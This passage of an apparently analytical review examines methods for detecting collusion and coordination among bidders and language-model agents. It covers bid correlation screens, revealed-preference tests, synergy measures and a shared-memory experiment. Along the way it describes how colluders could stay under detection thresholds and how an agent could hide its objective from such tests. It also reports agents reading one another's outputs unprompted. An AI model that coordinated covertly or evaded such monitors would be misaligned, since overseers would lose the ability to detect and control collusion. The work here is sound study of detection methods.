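Shared transactions may explain less than this suggests. Pahari and Canidio examined 15,097 candidate blocks, including losing ones, from eight minutes in December 2024. Exclusive transactions, which appeared in only one builder's blocks, accounted for 77% to 84% of the fees in winning blocks. The lower figure allows for senders who gave several builders separate transactions that did nearly the same thing. These near-duplicates could make bids move together even though the builders seem to have nothing in common. Only 7% to 8.4% of the value of exclusive transactions came from senders who always used the same builder, which means that many builders draw on the same senders at different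 times. But the sample is short and comes from a single relay, so it doesn't show how much of the correlation these links explain.

Legal business arrangements add to the problem. According to Pahari and Canidio, the builder BuilderNet is a joint project of two companies, one of which also runs its own builder. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found nine brands operating more than 35 builders on BSC, another blockchain. In Xu and colleagues' Ethereum data, one company ran six builders, and pairs of builders with the same owner typically had a correlation of about 0.91.

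Five of those pairs had correlations of up to 0.99 and almost never outbid each other for the lead. A conspiracy to match bids would look the same, and a screen designed to catch one would flag these legal pairs first. Xu and colleagues know of no behavioural statistic that distinguishes them from conspirators.

Colluders could cause proposers a substantial loss while staying below the threshold. Xu and colleagues estimate that five builders with a correlation of 0.50 would cost proposers 4.6% of their revenue, and two builders about 0.5%. Five builders with a correlation of 0.91 would cost them 10.6%. Colluders could evade the timing filter by submitting their bids at the same moment, but they would then look like one company with several identities.

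### Counting independent decision-makers

The test cannot distinguish conspiracy from common ownership, so Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators use it instead to count the independent decision-makers in a market. Regulators would treat bidders whose bids move together as a single decision-maker.

Xu and colleagues checked whether residual correlation could identify builders that public labels assign to the same company. A pair labelled as belonging to the same company had a higher correlation than a pair without that label 95% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.80, the test found 23 of the 24 known pairs and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the others. When they shuffled the ownership labels, the 95% figure fell to 50%, the level expected by chance. But the 24 pairs belong to only six companies, so the plausible range for the 95% figure is 75% to 99%.

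Counting owners instead of bidders can change how competitive a market looks. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares. One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized bidders that would produce the same concentration. The table uses each builder's share of leading bids on one day.

| What counts as one bidder | Number | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
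|---|---|---|---|
| Each bidding identity | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
| Each owner, using public labels | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Each owner, plus groups found by correlation | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

Most of the change comes from the labels. When Xu and colleagues grouped builders by correlation alone, the index rose by 42% to 143%, depending on the settings. Changing the order in which the program handled tied values was enough to make the result vary between 63% and 189%. Under one setting, the method split a single company's five builders into separate groups and merged two companies that have separate labels. The method is therefore more useful for suggesting which owners to check than for replacing ownership records.

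The labels were also incomplete, covering only 24 of the 48 builders on the day studied, partly because one of the two sources can identify a builder only after it has won a block. All of the ownership results come from that one day because adding more days would have reduced the coverage. The longer data set samples few of each day's auctions and rarely includes the winning blocks needed to match names to builders.

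Counting also avoids the question of blame. If two independent companies bid alike because they buy from the same supplier, counting them as one may correctly warn a seller that it has fewer real alternatives than it thought, but treating the same result as evidence that they conspired would be unfair.

### Whether the threshold applies to AI agents

Ethereum's builders do not run language models, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they connect their two experiments by argument rather than measurement. The correlation of 0.053 they found between copies of the same model is about a tenth of the lowest Ethereum threshold. Coupling of that size would be undetectable in a market like Ethereum's, but would also cost the seller very little.

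The threshold depends on the market. In the language-model experiment, every agent saw the same six features, the auditor knew all of them, and the average correlation between different models was close to zero. If the correlation for each pair of different models was also near zero, a longer record would keep lowering the threshold and the ordinary pairwise test would work. The Ethereum result applies to AI agents only to the extent that they share inputs the auditor cannot see, or respond to their inputs in similar ways.

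Agents' outputs can also become dependent when the agents observe each other. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the larger one often held a high price and the smaller one followed. If the follower responds a round later, their outputs may show little correlation within a round, so an auditor should also compare each agent's outputs with the other's earlier ones.

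### How alike different models are

Other research finds much more similarity between models than the auction experiment did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

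*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Xu and colleagues say their own result differs because a forecast has a right answer that all competent models approach, while a bid does not. The measure may also account for part of the correlation in forecasting, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

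Similar outputs can affect people even when no agent is trying to coordinate. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the employers had chosen independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. With language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the gap may overstate the effect of shared mistakes.

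Ross, So and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, the study closest to the auction experiment. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remainders were clearly correlated across models, and more strongly for more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation.

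Ross and colleagues express the consequence as a formula. If *N* agents' residuals each have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term approaches zero as the number of agents grows, but the second does not. In their data, the second term was 0.010 and the variance for a single model was 0.021, which implies a correlation of almost 0.5. Adding more models could therefore remove only about half of the variance.

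The two experiments measured different things. Ross and colleagues controlled only for the price gap, although the scenarios also varied recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views, so models that reacted to those in the same sensible way would look correlated. They also averaged each model's answers over five attempts, which removes much of the randomness that could hide a common response. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between different models disappeared once the auditor controlled for all the public features. The comparison of companies was also weak, because only three of the 21 pairs contained two models from the same company.

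Agents can do harm together just by responding in the same way to a shared input. In simulated markets where every trader was a language model, Ross and colleagues gave all the traders the same false commentary about an asset's value. Prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did with traders who bought and sold at random. With neutral commentary, the same models kept prices closer to the true value than the random traders did. An auditor who removed the effect of the commentary might find no coordination, even though the joint outcome was bad for everyone who relied on the price.

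The choice of baseline can change the result in studies of written answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models give nearly interchangeable answers to creative prompts. The original study's baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. The re-examination instead used answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs exceeded the original study's similarity threshold. The original study's pairs of answers to the same prompt still exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity was real.

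*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea much like counting decision-makers to text. The study asked 16 models from ten families to interpret 15 invented psychotherapy cases and measured how many distinct interpretations the answers amounted to. Its measure, the Vendi Score, counts two identical texts as one, two completely different texts as two, and two texts with a similarity of 0.8 as about 1.4. The 16 models together scored 1.69 on average, compared with 1.43 for repeated answers from a single model. All the answers to a case discussed the same patient in the same format, which would make even independent experts' answers look somewhat alike. Without a comparable group of human therapists, the score cannot show how much diversity the models' answers lacked.

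*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, found no study that had measured correlations between the positions of agents trading with real money. The laboratory evidence it reviews is mixed. In experiments by the US Federal Reserve, language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information, but another study found that models copied analysts' ratings when they could see them. If agents trading with real money behave the same way, how closely their trades move together will depend partly on whether they see the same ratings.

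## Testing whether a group acts as if it shared an objective

Agents whose outputs move together may be pursuing a shared objective, or they may only be reacting to the same news. The conduct tests described earlier look for joint profit maximisation, so they assume that the agents' objective is profit. Outside markets, an observer often doesn't know the agents' objective. Revealed preference, a method from economics, tests whether any objective could explain a series of choices, provided the observer knows what limits the agent faced each time.

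### Choices that no objective explains

Suppose an agent buys processor time and storage from a cloud provider. On Monday, a unit of processor time costs 1 and a unit of storage costs 2. The agent buys 1 unit of processor time and 2 of storage, written (1, 2), and spends 5. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and it buys (2, 1), again for 5.

On Monday, the agent could have bought Tuesday's bundle for only 4 and had money left over, so it must have preferred Monday's bundle. But Monday's bundle would have cost only 4 on Tuesday, so the agent must also have preferred Tuesday's. No fixed objective in which more is better fits both choices. If the agent had instead bought (2, 1) on Monday and (1, 2) on Tuesday, it would have spent 4 on the cheaper bundle each day, and there would be no contradiction.

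The economist Sydney Afriat turned this reasoning into a general test in 1967. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses it to infer what machines such as radars are trying to do. Let *x*ₜ be the agent's choice in round *t* and *p*ₜ the prices, so that *p*ₜ·*x* is what a bundle *x* would have cost that day. Afriat's theorem says that some objective explains every choice if, and only if, there are numbers *u*ₜ and *λ*ₜ > 0 such that, for every pair of rounds *s* and *t*,

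$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t)$$

Here *u*ₜ is how much the agent values the bundle it chose in round *t*, and *λ*ₜ is how much value a little more money would have added. If bundle *s* would have been cheaper in round *t*, the right-hand side is negative, so the agent must value bundle *s* less than bundle *t*. In the Monday and Tuesday example, each bundle would have to be worth less than the other.

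A computer can check these inequalities quickly, because *N* rounds give *N*² linear conditions on 2*N* unknowns. The theorem also implies that if any increasing objective fits, a concave one (one with no increasing returns) does too. The "prices" can be any known rates, monetary or not, at which an agent's actions use up a limited allowance.

### From one agent to a group

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, extend the test to groups. Their main example is a radar that tracks several drones to determine whether they are coordinating. The test requires the drones to be Pareto-efficient as a group, but they can have different objectives. A joint choice is Pareto-efficient if no other feasible choice would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

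In their definition, a coordinating group solves a weighted-sum problem in every round:

$$\max_{x^1,\dots,x^M}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mu^i f^i(x^i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_t\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{M}x^i\le 1$$

Each agent *i* has its own objective *f*ⁱ and a positive weight *μ*ⁱ, which reflects its priority in the group. The limit applies to everyone's use added together, and choosing 1 for it is only a matter of units. Any solution with positive weights is Pareto-efficient. To test for such a group, the observer looks for numbers that satisfy

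$$u^i_s - u^i_t \le \lambda^i_t\, p_t\cdot(x^i_s - x^i_t)$$

for every agent and every pair of rounds.

Sometimes an observer can see only the group's total. *The Revealed Preference Approach to Collective Consumption Behavior* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2008) develops a test for households, where records show what was bought but not who consumed it. A group passes if some way of splitting each total among its members would let every member pass individually. Any partial information about who consumed what narrows the possible splits and makes the test stricter. Without such information, a group with at least as many members as rounds always passes, because the observer can assign each round's whole total to a different member.

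### Independent agents pass too

The group inequalities are Afriat's inequalities written out once for each agent, with nothing connecting one agent to another. The group therefore passes if every agent pursues its own objective with its own budget and ignores the rest, as two strangers shopping in the same supermarket would.

Snow and Krishnamurthy's tutorial *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) anticipates part of this problem. It notes that drones maximising separately would act independently, and it adds the shared limit to tie them together. But the limit disappears from the inequalities. When the analyst sees each drone's actions, the inequalities cannot tell coordinating drones from independent ones, although Snow and Krishnamurthy say that their detector can.

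Fixed weights would make the test stricter. Suppose one cloud agent needs only storage and another needs only processor time. On Monday the storage agent has 4 to spend and buys (0, 2), while the other has 1 and buys (1, 0). On Tuesday their budgets swap, and they buy (0, 1) and (2, 0). Each agent passes when tested alone. But together they bought (1, 2) on Monday and (2, 1) on Tuesday, the same pair of bundles that no single objective could explain. A group with fixed weights would choose its totals as a single buyer would, so fixed weights cannot explain this record.

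Snow and Krishnamurthy state their theorem for weights that stay fixed across rounds, but the example shows that groups whose weights change can also satisfy their inequalities. The version in Krishnamurthy's monograph lets the weights vary. To test for fixed weights, the observer has to use the same *λ*ₜ for every agent in a given round.

Real groups may not keep their weights fixed. *Identification of Time-Varying Transformation Models with Fixed Effects* (2020) cites evidence that bargaining power within Japanese households shifts over time. But *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) tested a model in which couples' weights stay constant and could not reject it.

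Many independent agents would pass even the fixed-weight test. A firm that buys inputs until the next unit no longer pays for itself values an extra unit of money at exactly one unit of profit, so its *λ*ₜ is 1 in every round. A group of such firms would therefore pass the test even if none of them knew the others existed.

The shared limit is better evidence, but the observer has to check it separately. In the example with two cloud agents, one agent's spending fell from 4 to 1 and the other's rose from 1 to 4, while the total stayed at 5. Two rounds could be a coincidence. If the total stayed at 5 for 50 rounds while the shares kept shifting, something would have to be connecting the two budgets, such as an agreement between the agents or a quota that the cloud provider enforces on both.

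### Noisy records and the drone simulation

Real measurements contain errors, and a single error can make a perfectly consistent agent fail. Snow and Krishnamurthy therefore calculate the smallest slack *Φ* that lets every agent pass:

$$u^i_s - u^i_t \le \lambda^i_t\left[p_t\cdot(\bar{x}^i_s-\bar{x}^i_t)+\Phi\right]$$

where *x̄* is the measured choice. They compare it with the largest slack that measurement errors *ε* alone could require,

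$$\Psi = \max_{i,\;t\ne s}\; p_t\cdot(\varepsilon^i_t-\varepsilon^i_s)$$

The observer simulates *Ψ* many times, which requires knowing how the errors are distributed. If *Ψ* reaches *Φ* in at least a fraction *γ* of the simulations, the detector classifies the group as coordinating.

Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that this detector misses a coordinating group with probability at most *γ*. Their null hypothesis is that the group is coordinating, so the guarantee does not limit the chance of declaring coordination where there is none, which is the error that matters most to someone accused of it.

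Worse measurements also make a finding of coordination more likely. The contradictory Monday and Tuesday purchases need a slack of 1. If the errors in each measured quantity have a standard deviation of 0.1, noise alone would require that much slack about 0.2% of the time. This is below *γ* = 5%, so the observer would conclude that no objective fits. If the standard deviation is 0.5, noise alone would require that much slack about 52% of the time, and the same purchases would pass the test.

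The simulated example has three drones and ten rounds. Two numbers describe how each drone manoeuvres, and the radar's signal plays the part of prices, with each of its two components drawn at random between 0.1 and 1.1. The shared limit represents how precisely the drones allow the radar to track them on average. Their objectives are

$$f^1 = x_1x_2,\qquad f^2 = x_1+x_2,\qquad f^3=\sqrt{x_1}\,x_2$$

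with equal weights. For comparison, Snow and Krishnamurthy simulated an uncoordinated group in which each drone picked both its numbers at random between 0 and 1. They drew 500 noise samples to estimate *Ψ* and repeated the experiment 300 times at each noise level.

The share of simulated noise that reached *Φ* stayed at 1 throughout for the coordinating drones, so the detector would have detected them at any threshold. The share was lower for the random drones but rose with the noise, making false declarations more common. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest setting *γ* close to 1 when noise is low, which would reduce false declarations without missing the coordinating group in their simulation.

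This is good evidence that the detector can tell purposeful drones from random ones, but not that it can detect coordination. The simulation did not include drones that each pursued their own objective within their own limit, and these would satisfy the same inequalities as the coordinating group. The objectives are also an odd choice. The first and third are not concave, although the theorem assumes they are. An exact solution to the weighted-sum problem would give one drone the entire allowance each round, and in about 98% of rounds this would be the second drone.

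### Many objectives fit

When a record passes, the observer can construct an objective that explains it:

$$U(x) = \min_t\left\{u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x-x_t)\right\}$$

For a group, the observer does this for each agent. But many sets of numbers usually satisfy the inequalities, and each gives a different objective. For example, the consistent cloud agent bought (2, 1) on Monday and (1, 2) on Tuesday. With both *λ*s at 1, the inequalities require only that the values of the two bundles differ by no more than 1, so the agent may like them equally or prefer either one.

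The record still restricts what the agent could do next. Suppose both prices are 1 on Wednesday and the agent spends 3, which is enough to buy either of its earlier bundles. If it bought less than 1 unit of either item, its new bundle would have been cheaper on Monday or Tuesday than the one it bought that day, so the new choice would contradict the earlier one. The observer can therefore predict that it will buy between 1 and 2 units of each item, but not exactly how much.

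Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest that an analyst could also estimate the weights and learn which drones lead the group. The analyst would need some outside way to compare the drones' objectives, because doubling a drone's objective and halving its weight does not change the drone's outputs.

They also developed a more robust way to recover objectives from noisy data, which optimises for the worst case among all data distributions close to the observed one. They measured error as the largest distance between the efficient choices implied by the true objectives and those implied by the recovered ones. In simulations with three drones and five rounds, the robust method reduced the average error from about 6.0 to 5.1 and the worst-case error from about 6.5 to 5.7. Neither method's error changed much when the noise variance rose from 0.5 to 3, which suggests that even the lowest level of noise hid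 most of the useful information.

Agents can also hide their objectives. Krishnamurthy describes how a radar could choose slightly worse responses that only just pass Afriat's test, so that an adversary's estimate of its objective becomes unreliable. He cites simulations in which the radar hid its objective well with a small loss in performance.

An objective recovered from agents' behaviour describes how they act, which may differ from what their principals told them to do. *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of language-model agents, distinguishes the weight a prompt tells an agent to give a coalition's objective from the weight revealed by the agent's messages and actions. Agents told to collude may coordinate so badly that their behaviour reveals almost no weight on the coalition's objective.

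### How the constraints affect power

A single round always passes, since any choice is the best one under some objective. Two rounds are also a weak test. Suppose an agent with no objective faces the Monday and Tuesday prices, and each day picks at random among all the bundles that cost exactly 5 that day. Its two choices contradict each other only one time in nine, so three such agents would all pass about 70% of the time.

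More rounds help only if they make a contradiction possible. For choices in two rounds to contradict each other, each round's limit has to allow something that the other's rules out. If both prices rise, from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2.1), and the budget stays at 5, the agent can no longer afford its first choice, so nothing it does in the second round can contradict that choice.

Small price changes cause a different problem, because measurement errors can easily hide the contradictions they produce. With prices of (1, 1.1) and then (1.1, 1), a random agent would contradict itself fairly often, but a slack of only 0.45 would remove even the worst contradiction. At the original prices, removing the worst contradiction could take a slack of as much as 2.5.

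A radar can choose its signals and a cloud provider can set its prices, and Krishnamurthy gives a procedure for choosing them well. The observer starts with any series of prices and simulates agents that do not maximise anything, to see how often they pass the test. The observer then tries a small random shift of all the prices, tries the opposite shift, and moves the prices towards whichever lets fewer of these agents pass. The resulting series may not be the best possible, and it depends on the kind of aimless behaviour the observer simulates. The procedure cannot help the observer recognise independent agents that do maximise something, because they pass at any prices.

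### A test for equilibrium play

The group test assumes that each agent cares only about its own bundle, but in many settings what one agent wants depends on what the others do. One can then test whether the agents are at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Deb (2009), in *A testable model of consumption with externalities*, notes that this requirement by itself rules out very little, since almost any record fits some set of interdependent objectives. He therefore restricts the test to concave potential games.

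In a potential game, a single function *V* of everyone's choices rises whenever an agent makes a change that benefits itself. Drivers choosing between congested roads are a standard example. If *V* is smooth and strictly concave, the agents are at equilibrium exactly when they maximise it, so they behave as though they shared *V* as an objective even if each is selfish. The test looks for one value *v*ₜ per round for the whole group:

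$$v_s - v_t \le \sum_{i=1}^{M}\lambda^i_t\, p_t\cdot(x^i_s-x^i_t)$$

Adding up the agent-by-agent inequalities gives exactly this condition, with *v*ₜ equal to the sum of the agents' *u*ₜ. Every group that passes the test for Pareto efficiency therefore passes the potential-game test too, so the second result adds no information. The agents in such a group may be coordinating, playing a game or ignoring each other. Coordinating and playing a game can also coincide. *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (2025) points out that married couples in effect play a repeated game, in which an efficient arrangement can be an equilibrium.

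The potential-game test is more useful when the agent-by-agent test fails. Suppose two cloud agents pool their purchases to run jobs, and each job needs one unit of processor time and one of storage. On Monday one agent buys (1, 2) and the other buys (2, 1). On Tuesday they swap. Each day their combined purchases are (3, 3), enough for three jobs, and neither agent could increase that number by spending its own budget differently. But the first agent's record is the contradictory one from the start of this section, so the pair counts as not coordinating under the agent-by-agent test. The pair passes the potential-game test because that test allows each agent's choice to depend on the other's.

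| Group | Agent-by-agent test | Fixed weights | Potential-game test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent firms, each maximising profit | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| One agent buying storage and one buying processor time, with shifting budgets | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Two agents pooling purchases to run jobs | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two agents that both buy (1, 2) on Monday and (2, 1) on Tuesday | Fail | Fail | Fail |

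The potential-game test is very lenient, however. In a two-round record, a group fails only if every agent could have afforded, in each round, the bundle it chose in the other. Three agents choosing at random in the earlier example would pass 99.9% of the time, compared with 70% for the agent-by-agent test. Adding agents makes the test even easier to pass.

*Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (2015) applied both kinds of test to the electricity use of ten zones in Ontario over 79 days from January 2014. It used each day's average prices before and after noon. No zone's record satisfied Afriat's inequalities exactly. Six did after an allowance for noise, but the other four, Essa, West, Toronto and East, would have needed implausibly large errors. The ten zones together passed the potential-game test without any allowance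 for noise, and the recovered function suggested that they preferred to use power before noon.

The 2015 paper concludes that the zones behave like players in a potential game. But its version of the theorem also requires every agent in such a game to pass Afriat's test alone, and not all of the Ontario zones do. Krishnamurthy's 2025 statement of the theorem omits that condition. With ten zones and such a lenient test, the result is weak evidence that the zones were responding to each other. The prices were not an independent constraint either, because wholesale electricity prices depend partly on how much power people use, and cold weather can raise both.

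## Detecting group structure outside markets

The revealed-preference tests require information about what limited each agent's choices. Many records contain only posts, guesses or edits to a shared file, with no prices, budgets or quotas. Such records have no competitive benchmark, but an observer can still ask whether the group's behaviour carries information that no member's behaviour carries alone.

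### Information that only a group carries

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Here *P* is probability and the result is in bits. A fair coin toss gives one bit of information. In the two towns where sellers set prices by coin toss, the mutual information between the sellers' prices is 0 with separate coins and 1 bit with a shared coin. If the prices match on 80% of days, it is about 0.28 bits. Mutual information detects any kind of dependence, even when the residual correlation is zero.

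Time-delayed mutual information measures how well one agent's output now predicts another's later. Suppose one seller sets its price by tossing a coin every morning, and another copies that price a day late. Their prices on the same day share no information, but the first seller's price today exactly predicts the second's price tomorrow. The record would look the same if both sellers took their prices from a newsletter that reached the first seller a day earlier.

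The information that two agents' outputs give about a later event *T* has four parts:

$$I(\{X_1,X_2\};T) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S$$

Unique information (*U*₁ or *U*₂) is available from only one of the agents, redundant information (*R*) is available from either agent alone, and synergy (*S*) is available only from both together. In the table, each agent's output is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| What determines the later event | First agent alone | Second agent alone | Both together | Type of information |
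|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents always match, and the event copies them | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| The agents are independent, and the event copies the first | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Unique |
| The agents are independent, and the event is 1 if they differ | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Synergistic |

The rule in the last row is called "exclusive or". Someone who watches both agents can predict the event every time, but watching only the first doesn't help, because the event is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever that agent does.

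Coordination does not always produce synergy, so a search for synergy alone would miss some coordinated groups, such as the matched bidders that Xu and colleagues describe. Those bidders belong in the first row because either bid reveals the other.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten language-model agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses, don't know the group's size and can't send messages.

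If the target is 83 and ten agents each guess 8, the total is 80, which is too low. If they all move to 9, the total is 90, which is too high. Identical agents could alternate between 8 and 9 forever. To reach 83 using only these two guesses, three agents have to guess 9 while the other seven guess 8.

In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, each extra group member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about half, presumably because randomness stops identical agents from all making the same guess.

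The main experiment used the same model, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second prompt also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. All three prompts asked the agents to help their group. The success rate did not differ significantly between prompts.

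Riedl converted each guess into its distance from an equal share of the target and sorted the results into two levels, high and low. He then measured:

- *pairwise synergy*, the information about two agents' next guesses that only their current guesses together provide
- *the whole-group score*, which is how well the group's total error predicts its next total error, minus the sum of how well each member's guess predicts it
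- *information in triples*, which is how well three agents' guesses predict the next total error, and whether the third agent adds anything to the best pair

He also tested whether agents kept to distinct roles, for example by consistently guessing higher than the others.

A positive score does not prove coordination. Suppose three agents each toss a coin to decide whether to guess high or low. If most of them guess high, the game announces "too high" and all three guess low in the next round. Otherwise, they all guess high. The first round's total predicts the next total perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information, while each agent's guess alone gives only 0.19 bits. The whole-group score is 1 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.43, even though the agents are only responding to the same announcement.

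Pairwise synergy can mislead too, because Riedl's main measure of redundancy compares how much the two agents reveal without checking that they reveal the same thing. Suppose two unrelated agents each toss a coin in odd rounds and repeat the result in even rounds. Each agent's toss gives 1 bit about the pair's next outputs, and the two together give 2. Because the individual amounts are equal, the measure counts 1 bit as redundant and none as unique to either agent. The remaining bit is counted as synergy, even though the agents are unrelated.

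### What the shuffled controls showed

Riedl compared each group's scores with scores from shuffled versions of its own record. One method swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps each round's total but destroys any lasting roles. The other rearranges the rounds in blocks of two to break links over time. In the version of this second method that he describes in most detail, all the agents' guesses move together, which also disrupts each agent's own habits. Unrelated agents with strong habits could therefore still score higher than their shuffled record.

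He also removed each agent's straight-line trend over time. In a separate check, he subtracted the behaviour of a simple program that always guesses the midpoint and ignores the other agents. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. The last three rows give p-values, which conventionally count as significant below 0.05.

| Measure | Plain | Personas | Personas, told to consider others |
|---|---|---|---|
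| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| The same, with a more conservative method | 22% | 26% | 12% |
| Pairwise synergy with three levels, trend removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.99 |
| Pairwise synergy with three levels, midpoint program subtracted | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |
| Information in triples, trend removed | 0.97 | 0.85 | below 0.001 |

The third and fourth rows lead to opposite conclusions about which prompts produced synergy. Riedl prefers the fourth and concludes that only the agents told to consider others complemented each other in a way that shared trends and separate reactions to the feedback cannot explain. This control is sensible because shared feedback is the main innocent explanation for apparent synergy. But the result (p = 0.025) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three prompts.

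On the whole-group score, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But the results were significant when Riedl pooled the groups, which could happen if many of them showed a weak effect in the same direction. The pooled result may be useful to a researcher with 600 groups, but an observer with one record could not use it to decide whether that group was coordinating.

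The difference between prompts is clearest in the triples. When agents were told to consider the others, three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error, but no better than the best pair's did. Riedl concludes that the agents had aligned with the common feedback, which made their guesses redundant. These agents also had the least pairwise synergy in the main test, so an observer ranking groups by that score would have put them last, even though they had been told to complement each other.

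Distinct roles were more common with personas and most common under the third prompt. Groups with more of both synergy and redundancy did better, though neither alone predicted success. This fits the game, in which agents have to aim at the same total while making different guesses.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups for each prompt. Groups using the small Llama 3.1 8B usually got stuck and solved only 5.5% to 14% of games. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 solved 51% to 75%, and all three showed pairwise synergy in the pooled test. Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles because the feedback seemed contradictory, so Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

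### Short records and harmless synergy

Random noise looks like information in a short record. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of possible states of two unrelated variables and *N* is the number of observations, the average false reading is roughly

$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

In the pairwise test, two agents have four possible combinations of high and low guesses in each round, which gives 16 possible transitions between rounds. A 15-round game provides only 14 observed transitions, so noise alone adds about 0.46 bits to the score. With 1,000 observations, it would add less than 0.01 bits. Shuffled records are just as short and have a similar bias, so comparing against them removes much of the error, but the corrected score is still noisy.

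For this reason, Riedl limited most of his tests to pairs and triples, so these tests can miss patterns that involve more agents. Using only two levels also discards most of the detail in each guess. Successful groups stop early, so their records are shorter than those of failing groups. To deal with this, Riedl calculated synergy from the first ten rounds when he studied its effect on success.

Even a reliable finding of synergy would not show intent or harm. Riedl notes that simple learning programs and models of contagion can also produce synergy. In his game, synergy was part of what the designer wanted, and the agents' principals would have had no reason to object to it.

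### A task that no agent can finish alone

An observer who knows what each agent could have worked out alone has a much better benchmark. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this idea in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. Four agents received short arithmetic tasks, and two of them held halves of the same problem. In one run, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1326, but neither knew the other's number.

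The four agents also shared a storage area for intermediate results, though the prompt described it as part of each agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. If both agents answer 1326, someone who knows the tasks could infer from the two final answers that information has almost certainly passed between them.

A second researcher in the same group rebuilt the system from a written protocol without seeing the original code or results. In the table, a "cross-agent read" means that an agent opened an entry last written by another agent. Every agent in a run used the same model.

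| Model | Cross-agent read, original | Cross-agent read, rebuilt | Both answers correct, original | Both answers correct, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | too few valid runs | 34 of 50 | too few valid runs |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
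| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Abrahamsson and colleagues use "coordination" as shorthand for a cross-agent read, and they distinguish three claims that the word can make hard to tell apart. The first is that an agent had access to another's output, which is directly visible in the storage log.

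The second is that the output changed what the reader did. A test of this gave each agent a private store and left the prompt unchanged. GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell from 49 of 50 runs to none in the original system, and from 47 to none in the rebuilt one. This is strong evidence that the joint successes depended on the shared entries.

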